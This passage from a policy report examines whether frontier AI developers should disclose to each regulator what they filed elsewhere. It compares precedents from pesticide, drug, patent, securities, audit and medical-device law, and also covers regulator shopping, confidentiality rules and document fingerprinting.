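Besides showing that the two filings were inconsistent, Hospira had to prove that the examiner would have refused the patent claims if Belcher had disclosed the withheld information, and that Belcher had meant to deceive. The competitor's product was enough to prove the first point. The FDA file was crucial to proving the second, because Belcher's chief science officer, Darren Rubin, had worked on both applications and couldn't credibly claim not to know what the company had told the FDA. The court requires deception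 to be "the single most reasonable inference" from the evidence, and Hospira might not have met that high standard if separate people had prepared the two filings.

The patent office tried to close this loophole. Soon after the ruling, two senators asked it to reduce conflicting statements to federal agencies, as Cooley's *Inconsistent Positions at FDA and USPTO Render Patent Unenforceable* (2021) describes. In July 2022 the office published a notice on the duties of disclosure and reasonable inquiry, which told applicants to check that what they say about an invention is consistent with what they have told other agencies, including the FDA, and to submit any material information they gave those agencies. It also warned companies not to separate their patent lawyers from the people who deal with the FDA in order to keep such information from the patent office.

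The notice clarified existing duties and added no new penalty. Its effect is hard to measure. Most patents never reach a trial, so most such contradictions would never come to light. An applicant might judge the risk to be small, but a court that finds deception makes the whole patent unenforceable, and rivals have a strong financial incentive to look for it.

### What foreign companies publish at home

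Securities law has the simplest version of this requirement. A foreign company with shares listed in the United States usually reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) less often than an American one. Between annual reports, it uses Form 6-K to give the SEC what it has already disclosed elsewhere. The form covers material information that the company "makes or is required to make public" under its home country's law, files with a stock exchange that publishes it, or distributes to its shareholders. The instructions list typical subjects, including changes in management, financial results, major lawsuits and, since 2023, material cybersecurity incidents. The company must send the information promptly after it becomes public, with an English translation or, for some documents, an English summary.

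A Japanese carmaker that announces a fall in profits in Tokyo sends the SEC the same announcement instead of writing a second one. This costs the company little and removes most opportunities to tell American investors something different. The duty also covers information a company was required to publish at home but didn't, so a company that broke its home country's disclosure law by withholding information would break the American rule too.

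Form 6-K disclosures are easy to check, though, because the information is public and any investor who reads Japanese can compare the two versions. The form does not cover a confidential letter to the Japanese regulator unless something else requires the company to disclose it. Companies also have some discretion over what is material. A report on Form 6-K doesn't carry all the legal liability of a document formally filed with the SEC, although the general ban on securities fraud still applies. There is little evidence on how often companies leave something out.

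### What makes such a duty work

The table puts the rules side by side. The pesticide rule has two rows because the EU changed how it works in 2021.

| Field | What the company must provide | What triggers the duty | Who might notice an omission | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides, studies before 2021 | Every study performed, or a justification | An application for approval or renewal | Officials or researchers who compare foreign files | No known penalty |
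| Pesticides, studies since 2021 | Notice of each study, then the study | Commissioning a study | EFSA, from the company's or laboratory's notice | Invalid application, six-month delay |
| Medicines, EU | Approvals and refusals elsewhere | An application | Officials, from other agencies' published decisions | Refusal or loss of approval |
| Medicines, US | Relevant data from any country | An application, then safety updates | Officials, from foreign reviews and publications | Refusal; criminal fines in serious cases |
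| Patents, US | Information that contradicts the applicant's case | Knowing of it during the application | A rival, during a lawsuit | Unenforceable patent |
| Securities, US | Material information disclosed at home | Disclosure at home | Any investor | Action by the SEC |

Being able to discover omissions probably matters most. The old pesticide rule was clearly worded for thirty years, but it relied on the company to reveal what it had left out, and a quarter of the studies that Mie and Rudén examined were missing. The researchers could detect this only because a second regulator held the studies and had published information about them. The laboratory notice, the published refusal and the rival's lawsuit all give someone other than the filer a way to find out. Officials can do some of this without a new law. BfR said that when it leads an assessment, it generally checks the reports of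 foreign agencies such as the EPA for studies that the EU hasn't received.

The trigger should also be an event that anyone can date, such as a company commissioning a study or a foreign agency refusing an application. A rule that covers only "relevant" or "material" information leaves the decision to the company, and a company that wants its product approved tends to judge unfavourable studies irrelevant. Url made this complaint about the pesticide industry. Companies can't avoid some judgement about how much detail to provide, but they don't need it to report that the other filing exists.

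The evidence on sanctions is thinner. The pesticide companies risked almost nothing, but that doesn't prove fines would have changed their behaviour, since some seem to have sincerely believed they were complying. An advantage of EFSA's six-month delay is that officials can impose it without proving intent. Belcher lost much more, but that required a rival willing to pay for the case, and the trial court's decision came four years after the patent was granted. The novel food rejections are a reason to be cautious about automatic penalties, because they were mainly over paperwork that had little to do with the dangers the rule was meant to reveal.

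New York's clause requiring copies of federal incident reports is clear about when a copy is due, and violations can be fined. But the state's office would learn that a copy was missing only if a federal official mentioned the incident or it became public.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Pesticide regulators can count studies because everyone agrees on what a study is. Official guidelines set out how to test for harm to the developing brain, and laboratories must document each study and write a final report even if they stop it early. The same chemical can go through the same test in Kansas and in England. AI developers have no comparable standard tests. They write many of their own tests, change them often, and run them on models that are still changing.

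Suppose Larkfield runs its 100 cyberattack tasks on 12 versions of its model, with safeguards on and off, and with three sets of software tools. It then has 72 scores from a single test. If it had to notify a regulator of every "study", it could reasonably register one or 72. The regulator might miss the score that matters among 72 registrations, while a single registration would still let Larkfield choose the most flattering result. A law that copied the pesticide rule would first have to define a study, and developers could redesign their testing faster than legislators could amend the definition.

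AI developers also do much of their testing themselves, so there is often no outside laboratory to send a second notice. Independent evaluators could send one for some tests, and the European Code already requires such evaluators for many models. But an evaluator who depends on the developer for access, and perhaps for the next contract, may be less willing to report than a laboratory that the law requires to report.

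The sanctions don't transfer easily either. A pesticide company can't sell its product until the EU has approved the active substance, which makes a six-month delay expensive. The American states have no approval to delay or refuse, so they would have to rely on fines, and a $1 million fine would probably trouble a large developer much less than a late release.

No public authority holds a file on AI models that outsiders could use the way the researchers used the EPA's, so someone in government would have to make the comparison.

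The pesticide rule is a much closer comparison for submissions with a date, an author and a recipient, such as an incident report, a European model report or an outside evaluator's finished report. These are easy to list, and regulators can agree on whether one exists without agreeing on how to test a model. The rule is much less helpful for the thousands of internal test runs behind them.

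## Could a developer shop for the most lenient regulator?

A company that deals with several regulators could choose the authority or assessor most likely to give the answer it wants, which lawyers call forum shopping, or it could go to all of them and tell each one what suits the company. A disclosure duty might help with both problems, but forum shopping helps a company only where one approval is enough. If it needs every regulator's approval, it still has to satisfy the strict ones.

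### One approval or all of them

Suppose Larkfield's model is unsafe, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of passing it anyway. Larkfield needs one approval and can try three reviewers, who judge independently. The chance that all three catch the problem is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that at least one passes the model. With five reviewers, that chance rises to 41%. If Larkfield instead needs approval from all three of the original reviewers, its chance falls to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

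Real reviewers don't judge independently. They may rely on the same tests, or read the same filing with a result missing. The table shows what happens if each reviewer still errs 10% of the time but they share some or all of their mistakes. In the middle row, they all reach the same answer in half of cases and judge independently in the other half.

| How the mistakes are related | At least one of three passes the model | At least one of five passes it | All three pass it |
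|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27% | 41% | 0.1% |
| Shared half the time | 19% | 25% | 5% |
| Always shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When reviewers make the same mistakes, a developer gains less by shopping among them, but requiring approval from all of them also gives much less protection. In the middle row, an unsafe model is about fifty times as likely to get past all three reviewers as it would be if they judged independently.

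A developer can also make reviewers more likely to err by telling them only what suits it. If Larkfield leaves its worst test result out of every filing, and each reviewer then has a 50% chance of passing the model, the chance that all three pass it is 12.5%, even if they judge independently. So requiring every reviewer's approval protects well against a lenient reviewer but poorly against incomplete filings.

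A reviewer who doesn't know about an earlier refusal can also underestimate the risk that a model is unsafe. Suppose that one in ten submitted models is unsafe, and that reviewers independently make mistakes 10% of the time in both directions. A model that passes its only review has about a 1.2% chance of being unsafe. If another reviewer had already refused it, the chance is 10%, even though the second reviewer did the same work. The first reviewer was wrong in nine out of ten of these cases, so a company that asks for a second opinion may well deserve one, but the second reviewer needs to know that it is giving a second opinion.

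### How much choice do today's laws leave?

Larkfield has little to gain from choosing between regulators, because it has to satisfy each state and EU authority separately. The American states also don't issue approvals that a company could seek from the most lenient one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since developers will operate their models in those states as well as in the rest of the country.

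Few developers would stay out of the strict states to avoid some quarterly summaries and an audit, though in principle they could. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

Mutual recognition, where one regulator accepts another's approval as its own, would let a developer shop for the most lenient regulator, because that regulator's approval would be valid everywhere. If a single body made the decision, a developer couldn't choose its regulator, but one mistake would be enough to let an unsafe model through. In the example with independent reviewers, replacing them with a single reviewer would raise the chance of this from 0.1% to 10%.

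Illinois already lets developers comply with its whole Act by meeting a designated federal standard, and lets them revoke that choice later. California and New York accept a federal standard only in place of their incident rules. Illinois requires the federal standard to match its own rules and include independent audits, so a developer could gain little from the written requirements. It might still prefer the federal government if it expected more lenient enforcement, but Illinois could sue a developer that failed to meet the federal standard.

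Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the voluntary federal review of new models could lead to such a standard if the administration added requirements on audits, incidents and risk assessment.

### The ethics boards that nobody had to tell

Before researchers in the United States test a drug on people, a committee that protects research subjects, called an institutional review board, has to approve the study. In 1998 the inspector general of the US health department reported having "heard of a few situations" in which companies or researchers who disliked one board's review had switched to another without telling the new board about the first. The inspector general recommended requiring disclosure of earlier reviews.

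The FDA considered such a duty in *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), a notice requesting public comment. The inspector general was concerned that a second board might not know what had worried the first, but, as the notice pointed out, had never objected to a company challenging a refusal or going to another board.

The notice shows that a simple duty to disclose can quickly become complicated. The FDA asked whether companies should report approvals as well as refusals, and whether a board's request for significant changes counted as unfavourable. It also asked whether researchers should have to report a board's refusal of someone else's application for the same study if they knew about it. The FDA recognised that it might struggle to detect violations, because the inspector general had proposed that companies inform only the boards.

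The FDA also worried that a board might follow a well-known institution's decision even if that decision was poorly founded, and so approve or reject a study "defensively". Disclosure would then make the boards' mistakes more alike, which is relevant to the arithmetic. A board that received the earlier board's reasons could check them, but boards didn't generally have to record their reasons for approving a study.

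The FDA gave up the idea in *Institutional Review Boards* (2006). It had received 55 comments, and most of the commenters had little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping and didn't consider it a significant problem. Many feared that exchanging information between boards would add a lot of work without protecting anyone, especially in studies with several sites, and that waiting for the information would delay reviews. The office that oversees research funded by the health department also saw no reason to believe that shopping happened regularly. The FDA concluded that shopping either didn't occur or wasn't serious enough to justify a rule "at this time", and left itself free to return to the subject.

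The comments are weaker evidence than they may seem. A board has no first-hand knowledge of an earlier refusal that nobody told it about, and a company that had shopped successfully had little reason to tell the FDA. But the inspector general had only anecdotes, and nobody supplied the figures that the FDA's notice had asked for. The case shows how hard it is to justify a disclosure duty when the lack of one hides the problem. In a later rule, the FDA (2009) required boards to register and state how many active studies they had reviewed, which makes inspections easier but doesn't tell a board about an earlier refusal.

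The objection about workload is less persuasive for frontier AI because there are only a few companies like Larkfield, which files with seven authorities. The FDA, by contrast, was considering a duty for every company and researcher who sought a board's approval.

### Europe's question about earlier refusals

Medical device manufacturers in Europe can shop around much more. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body generally has to assess the manufacturer's product or procedures, and the manufacturer chooses the body. There are 51 notified bodies designated under the Medical Device Regulation, according to a Council of the EU document, and one certificate is enough for the whole EU market.

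Article 53 of the regulation, which the European Union adopted in 2017, lets manufacturers choose a notified body but limits their ability to shop around. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at the same time for the same assessment. It must also declare whether it has withdrawn an application from another body before that body decided, and give information about any earlier application that another body refused. The declaration in Annex VII of the AI Act covers only whether the same application is with another body.

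The part about withdrawals matters because a manufacturer that expects a refusal can withdraw first and then truthfully say that nobody has refused its device. The regulation also provides a second source for this information, because the notified body must tell the others about the withdrawal through a shared electronic system and enter refused certificates there, where the public can see them. National authorities and the Commission exchange information on how often certificates move from one notified body to another.

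Refusals often have little to do with safety, though. According to Emergo by UL's *MDR and IVDR Notified Body Survey Data Through June 2023*, 75% of refusals happened because the notified body wasn't authorised for that type of device or because the application was incomplete. If a notified body knew only that another had refused a device, it might suspect a danger when the manufacturer had just forgotten some documents. In the same survey, 71% of notified bodies needed more than 13 months to issue a certificate for a product. This probably discourages shopping too, since a manufacturer that starts again can lose another year.

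Article 53 at least shows that such a declaration can be routine. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that notified bodies had received 26,185 applications under the regulation by June 2024. It is much harder to tell whether the declarations have reduced shopping, because a manufacturer that hid a refusal by a non-EU assessor would fill in the form the same way as an honest one.

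### Companies that change their auditor

The best evidence on shopping comes from financial audits. A public company in the United States chooses and pays the firm that audits its accounts, and it needs only one audit opinion. In a mid-1980s speech, an SEC official said opinion shopping seemed to be increasing.

A company that loses or dismisses its auditor must now disclose the change within four business days, on a separate form. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* warns that companies can't wait for the annual report to do so. According to Perkins Coie, the disclosure must cover whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, any adverse or qualified opinions in the past two financial years, and any disagreements between the company and the auditor.

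To keep the company from giving the only account of the change, the SEC also requires it to ask its former auditor for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees with that account. SEC staff have clarified that if the auditor declines, the company should say so. The small-company version of the rule, SEC's *Changes In and Disagreements With Accountants on Accounting and Financial Disclosure* (2007), also required a company to state whether it had allowed the old auditor to answer the new one's questions about a disagreement. The company also had to disclose whether it had consulted the new auditor about certain accounting questions before hiring it. Otherwise a company could ask several firms how they would treat a doubtful item, then hire the one with the most convenient answer.

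Companies still appear to shop for auditors. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) summarises a study of about 3,560 American companies that had made losses or were running short of cash. The researchers estimated that 57% had shopped for an opinion. Auditors gave a going-concern warning, which expresses substantial doubt that a company will survive the near future, to 16% of these companies and 28% of the others.

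The researchers also looked at 142 companies that later filed for bankruptcy, where a warning would have been useful to investors. In this group, 45% of the shoppers had received a clean opinion, compared with 19% of the rest, which suggests that the earlier figures don't just reflect healthier shoppers. Companies that shopped and switched auditors also had more misstatements in their accounts, while those that shopped and stayed did not. The researchers suggest that a new auditor gives in more easily because it needs to keep the client long enough to recover the cost of taking it on.

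The researchers inferred shopping from a statistical model because they couldn't observe it directly. The model predicted whether a company would be more likely to avoid a warning by staying or by switching, and the researchers counted the company as a shopper if it made the more favourable choice. Some of those companies must have had ordinary reasons for their choice, such as a lower fee, so the 57% is best treated as a rough estimate.

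Shopping fell sharply in 2004–2006, after Congress had created a national body to oversee auditors, and then returned to its earlier level. The rules on announcing a change of auditor evidently didn't stop it. They may have made it rarer, but the study can't test that. The rules also can't reveal a company that shops by keeping its current auditor.

### Auditors under the Illinois law

In AI, shopping looks easiest under the Illinois audit requirement. A large developer will choose and pay its own auditor. The law limits financial ties between the two, but its audit provisions don't require a developer to explain why it changed auditors, or a new auditor to contact the old one. If a developer dismissed an auditor who was about to criticise it, there might be no report to publish.

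Even an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework can be lenient. OpenAI and the Midas Project read the same line of OpenAI's framework in opposite ways, and two auditors could do the same. One would find that OpenAI had complied when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and the other would report a material deviation. A developer could learn which reading an auditor favoured by asking hypothetical questions before signing the contract.

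Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. That would limit developers' choice of auditor for a while. It could also make each auditor more dependent on its clients, because there are so few large developers that losing one could cost an auditor much of its business.

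The European Code's rule on including external reports gives some protection against shopping for lenient outside evaluators, since a signatory can't commission three reports and send the AI Office only the best one. Voluntary government testing has no such rule, so a developer unhappy with one institute could invite another next time and publicise only the more favourable result.

### Should regulators compete for developers?

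*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers choose among several private regulators licensed by a government commission. A developer could opt in to one of them, follow its safety standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of its model couldn't sue the developer for damages unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

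Ball argues that a single regulator tends to make its rules more complex and expensive over time, and that competition between regulators would limit this. Regulators could try different methods, such as using AI to write tests and monitor companies, and the better methods would spread. They could also specialise, for example in models whose weights anyone can download, which need different safeguards from models a company keeps on its own servers. The argument is strong because nobody knows which safety tests work best, and a national regulator that picked the wrong ones would impose them on everybody.

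The state laws are some evidence that rule-makers can improve on one another's work. Illinois adopted the mandatory audits California's legislators had dropped, and New York tightened California's deadline for incident reports. But these states weren't competing for developers' business. A developer with customers in New York has to follow New York's law wherever its offices are, so the state has much less to lose by being strict than a private regulator whose clients can leave.

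Ball draws on work by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who expect companies to choose between private regulators by comparing the cost and efficiency of their services. The public would want them to compare safety too. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent private regulator's licence, and all of its clients would then lose their protection from lawsuits. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a lax regulator, since it could lose that protection if another client's model caused a major harm.

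The threat may be least believable in the case that matters most, when most large developers have joined the same lax regulator. The commission would then have to expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once, and it would come under great pressure not to. Ball calls the mechanism blunt. It also depends on someone discovering the negligence, which could take a very long time when disasters are rare. If one regulator's clients caused a catastrophe every 20 years on average and another's every 40, a few years of accident records would not be enough to tell the two regulators apart.

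Ball also expects developers to value their certificates because business customers would trust them. The audit study suggests that reputation has some effect. Companies that shopped and switched still found an auditor, but it tended to be a firm outside the four largest, with less reputation to protect. Ball's outline does not require a developer that changes private regulators to tell the new one what the old one found. A rule like Article 53 could easily be added to the proposal, and the regulators would still compete.

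Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits or evaluations before release, but none has become law. If one passes, whether a developer can shop for a lenient evaluator will depend largely on who chooses the evaluator.

### Choosing where to release first

Larkfield could also launch its model in the United States in March and wait until September to offer it in the EU. The AI Office would then receive the model report up to six months later than it otherwise would. If the model had caused no disaster by September, Larkfield could cite that as evidence that it was safe.

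The delay could help the AI Office too, because it would have six months of incidents and outside research to compare with the model report, much as the European drug regulator often has later data than the FDA. Larkfield would also have no American approval to show in Brussels. It might have staggered the launch for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing power, so no one could infer its motives from the dates alone.

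The order of release affects which regulator would benefit from a disclosure duty. In September Larkfield could list all its American filings for the AI Office. The three states received their filings first, so they would learn about the European model report only if Larkfield had to update the lists it gave them in March.

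## What happens to confidential information?

A list of Larkfield's filings would reveal little, but the filings themselves contain material that could do harm if it leaked. Each extra copy adds to that risk. If each authority had a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1% with one copy and about 6.8% with copies at all seven of Larkfield's authorities.

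### Who gets hurt by a leak

Trade secrets matter mainly to the company. The European model report describes a model's architecture, and Larkfield's rivals would want to know how it trained its model and on what data. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers give such details only to governments and share test results and incident reports more widely. They admit that the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because a technique that makes a model safer can also be one of its capabilities.

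Legal advice is sensitive for the company too. If Larkfield's lawyers wrote a memo on whether the company was at fault for the Spanish blackout, the two people injured would find it useful in court.

A leak of security details or dangerous-capability results could hurt people who have nothing to do with the company. A description of how Larkfield stores its model weights would help someone steal them, and a working jailbreak or a list of the biological tasks the model does best would help an attacker.

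Incident reports can contain personal data, such as injured people's medical details or the name of the operator who told the model to stop. An employee who reported a danger could lose their job if the employer found out.

Classified test results could show a hostile government which attacks American officials fear and how good their testers are. A developer's staff could also be prosecuted for passing the results to anyone without clearance, and most of the officials who would read Larkfield's filings in Sacramento or Brussels probably don't have it.

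### What the secrecy rules allow

California exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use and employees' reports from its public records law. The statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, also limits access to the internal-use summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The list of recipients doesn't include foreign governments, and the permission to share doesn't cover the internal-use summaries.

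New York's rules are looser. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting*, DIGIT may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and it "may" consider the risks but doesn't have to. The wording doesn't limit those entities to American ones. DIGIT could apparently send Larkfield's quarterly summary to the AI Office, while Cal OES has no express power to send its own copy there.

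In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and notified bodies to keep what they learn confidential. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists the interests to be protected, including trade secrets, national security and the integrity of legal proceedings. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

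Article 78 also sets conditions for exchanging confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and must fit the relevant international and trade agreements, and the Commission or the member state must have a confidentiality arrangement with the foreign regulator that guarantees adequate protection. No such arrangement with California, New York or Illinois appears to be public, so the AI Office probably can't send Larkfield's model report to any of them on its own initiative. Larkfield can send it to them itself, because Article 78 restricts only what officials do with the report.

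Companies can also misuse secrecy. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that trade-secret claims would make the AI Act harder to enforce.

### Secret terms for voluntary testing

Much less is known about the terms on which governments test models. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI but gave no confidentiality terms. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, evaluators from across government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. OpenAI and Anthropic also have updated agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

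The June executive order limits voluntary early access to 30 days. Its conditions, as quoted by the law firm DWT (2026), include "appropriate confidentiality" and "nondisclosure requirements". It isn't clear from the quoted words whether these bind the government, the developer or both. The order also calls for a classified process to measure models' cyberattack skills, so a developer might have a government score that it isn't allowed to disclose.

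The text of the resulting seven-page framework could answer this, but the government has refused to release it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that after Protect Democracy sued for the records, officials found 30, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all. The officials cited three exemptions in the federal records law, for classified information, information that other statutes protect, and internal deliberations or legal advice. In TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, a White House spokesperson defended keeping even unclassified parts of the scheme from the public.

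A state legislator who drafts a disclosure duty today can't know whether it would force a developer to break a promise to the federal government. The safest law would exempt classified results and anything a federal agreement lawfully forbids the developer to reveal, but would require the developer to say when it is relying on the exemption. If the existence of a test is itself classified, the developer couldn't disclose that it is relying on the exemption for that test.

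### Protected in one place, public in another

The main obstacle to sharing filings is that one government's secrecy rules don't bind another government that receives the filing. Reports that DIGIT passes to other governmental entities are exempt from New York's records law, but the state can't decide what a federal agency or the European Commission must release.

If New York required Larkfield to send it a copy of the European model report, the state's AI law would not exempt that copy from public requests, because the exemption covers only incident reports and reports on internal use. To withhold the copy from a journalist who asked for it, DIGIT would have to rely on the general exception for trade secrets and competitive harm. It might have to defend withholding each passage in court, and much of a safety argument is not a trade secret.

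The same thing can happen in the other direction. California exempts Larkfield's quarterly summary from disclosure outright. If the AI Office held a copy, the EU's general law on access to documents would apply, and that law protects commercial interests unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. In 2019 the EU's General Court overturned the European Food Safety Authority's refusals to release unpublished studies of glyphosate, a weedkiller, despite the manufacturers' commercial interests and their expectation that the studies would stay confidential. The court relied on a special rule about emissions into the environment, which would rarely help someone asking about an AI model.

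Legislators could fix most of this problem with one sentence that gives a copy of a filing the same exemption from disclosure as a filing made directly to the regulator. The exemption would also have to cover the list of filings, because readers can tell from an entry like "incident report, AI Office, 5 May" that something went wrong.

A disclosure duty would add less to the risk from lawsuits than developers might fear. If the two people injured in the blackout sued Larkfield in an American court, their lawyers could demand the European incident reports from Larkfield itself. An exemption from public records law wouldn't stop them, though a judge could order them to keep the documents confidential. Belcher's correspondence with the FDA became evidence against it this way, without any duty to give the patent office a copy. A second regulator's copy mostly matters if it becomes public and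 the plaintiffs learn from it what to ask for.

Legal advice is an exception because a company can lose the protection American courts normally give it by voluntarily showing it to an outsider. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question, including the one that covers California, apply this rule even when the outsider is a government agency. A disclosure duty should therefore exclude lawyers' memos entirely, since regulators need the facts about a model but not the company's legal opinion of them.

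### Would developers share less?

Developers can object that they will tell each government less if they know others will read what they share. The objection is most plausible for what they share voluntarily, such as model access or an early call about a strange event. OpenAI might have delayed its early message to the Commission about the Hugging Face attack, or made it vaguer, if it had known that the message would also reach California's Attorney General, who later sued the company. There is no way to check this, but a cautious lawyer would at least have mentioned the risk.

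The best evidence comes from older reporting systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews nine safety-critical industries in the United States. In aviation, people can report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The paper also cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if opponents in a lawsuit couldn't obtain the reports through legal discovery.

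Confidentiality alone isn't enough to get companies to take part. The federal rail regulator copied the aviation system, and NASA ran both, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined the rail version. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

This evidence supports the objection only in part. The physicians said what they would do, which can differ from what they actually do. They and the airline staff are also individuals who fear for their careers, while an AI developer is a company with a legal department. Both groups were worried about punishment and lawsuits, so they seem to care less about how many officials read a report than about what those officials can do with it.

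The objection is much weaker for submissions that the law requires. Larkfield can't stop sending the AI Office its model report just because New York will see a copy. Mandatory reporting can also supply most of a regulator's information. Wei and Heim cite one estimate that about 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database come from manufacturers who are required to file them. They also cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10% on average.

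A developer could still comply by writing less or testing less. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies sometimes deliberately keep less thorough records when they fear lawsuits. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. The American state laws are more vulnerable to this than the European Code, because they set no minimum number of assessments and the Code provides for outside evaluators.

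One answer is to restrict what a second authority may do with a voluntary submission. New York could read what Larkfield told CAISI, for instance, but could not fine the company based on that document alone. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers from legal liability that arises from reporting. Such protection needs limits, or a company in Cruise's position could send its most damaging evidence to every regulator and then claim that none of them may use it. New York should be free to act on the same facts if it finds them through its own inquiry.

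Even then the compromise may fail. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely work well for both learning lessons and punishing, because the two aims call for opposite designs. The developers' objection can at least be tested for model access. If CAISI did far fewer evaluations after a state adopted a disclosure duty, and nothing else had changed, the developers would have been right.

### Four ways to share without publishing

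Regulators don't have to choose between full copies and nothing. Other industries use several arrangements in between, and the table compares four of them.

| Technique | What the second regulator learns | What it can miss | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare list of filings | Which documents exist, with dates and recipients | Everything in them | The developer |
| Redacted copy | The argument and some of the evidence | Whatever the developer blacked out | The developer |
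| Waiver | Whatever the first regulator shows or discusses | Differences that neither regulator thinks to raise | The developer and both regulators |
| Confidentiality commitment | The same, without asking each developer | The same, and any trade secrets it excludes | Both regulators |

A list is the safest of the four and is still quite useful. With one, the three states would have known in September that the AI Office had received a final report on the blackout, while they still had only the first report. Whether the law should require a list or full copies also depends on cost and enforcement, which this report covers later.

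The usefulness of a redacted copy depends on who redacts it. If Larkfield sends New York its European report with the sentence "With safeguards off, the model completed [redacted] of the tasks", the official can't tell whether the missing figure is 8% or 62%. But the official learns that Larkfield ran the test with the safeguards off, and can ask for the figure. California already requires developers to explain the redactions in their published documents and keep the unredacted versions for five years, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The same rule would suit redacted copies sent to regulators.

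Waivers are common in merger control, where companies often need approval from several countries. American law strictly limits what the federal competition authorities may disclose from a merger filing. In 1985, two federal appeals courts held that the authorities couldn't show such filings even to state attorneys general. So merging companies sign waivers that let, for example, American and European officials discuss their documents. The two American authorities published a model waiver in 2013. Waivers commonly leave out legal advice, partly because European competition law, unlike American law, doesn't protect advice from a company's in-house lawyers.

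Merging companies usually sign waivers because they want the authorities to finish at about the same time and not demand incompatible changes to the deal. Larkfield has less to gain, since no American state has to approve its model, but it might sign to avoid answering the same questions five times. Officials would learn something from a refusal, though a company can have honest reasons to refuse. Even a signed waiver might not be enough for California's internal-use summaries, because the law limits access to people who need to know, whether or not the developer consents.

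Drug regulators have gone further by promising to protect the information they receive from each other. The FDA and its European counterparts first signed confidentiality arrangements in 2003, which let officials exchange unpublished assessments without asking the company every time. Trade secrets, such as details of how a company makes a drug, remained harder to share. The FDA could not give European officials complete inspection reports, including trade secrets, until a new commitment in 2017 allowed it.

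A similar commitment between the AI Office and DIGIT would satisfy one of Article 78's conditions, and New York's law seems to allow it. California's legislators would probably have to add foreign regulators to the list of permitted recipients first. The drug agencies' experience suggests that this could take years. Even when earlier arrangements allowed the FDA and the EMA to talk, they sometimes disagreed because they had different clinical data. A commitment works best with a list of filings, because officials can't ask for a document they don't know exists.

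### What a fingerprint can prove

A hash function makes it possible to compare two documents without showing them to anyone. It turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, often called its fingerprint. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" has a fingerprint that begins with d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end, the fingerprint begins with ef537f25, and the rest is different too.

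For practical purposes, two different files never have the same fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct a long report from its fingerprint. An official in Brussels could therefore read a file's 64-character fingerprint over the phone to a colleague in New York to check whether they have the same file. Suppose the AI Office has Larkfield's model report, which gives the cyberattack score as 62%.

| What New York holds | Do the fingerprints match? | How much the difference matters |
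|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Yes | There is none |
| The same report with one comma removed | No | Not at all |
| The same report with "62%" changed to "8%" | No | It could change a decision |

The officials would get the same answer in the second and third cases. Worse, the two authorities ask Larkfield different questions, so the fingerprints of its filings would almost never match even if the company were honest. Larkfield could fingerprint each chapter separately, which would show where two versions of a report differ but not how.

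An official could work out a short statement from its fingerprint by testing guesses. If they knew that a file contained only the sentence "The model completed N% of the tasks", with a whole number in place of N, they could fingerprint all 101 possible versions and see which one matched. Larkfield can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the file before fingerprinting it, and keeping the string secret until someone has to check the document.

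Fingerprints are more useful for proving that a document hasn't been altered since it was listed. Larkfield could put the fingerprint of its European model report in the list it gives New York on 1 March 2027. If the state obtained the report during an investigation two years later, it could check in seconds whether this was the file Larkfield had listed. The state would still have to ask the AI Office whether it had received the same file.

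## How can regulators work from the same evidence?

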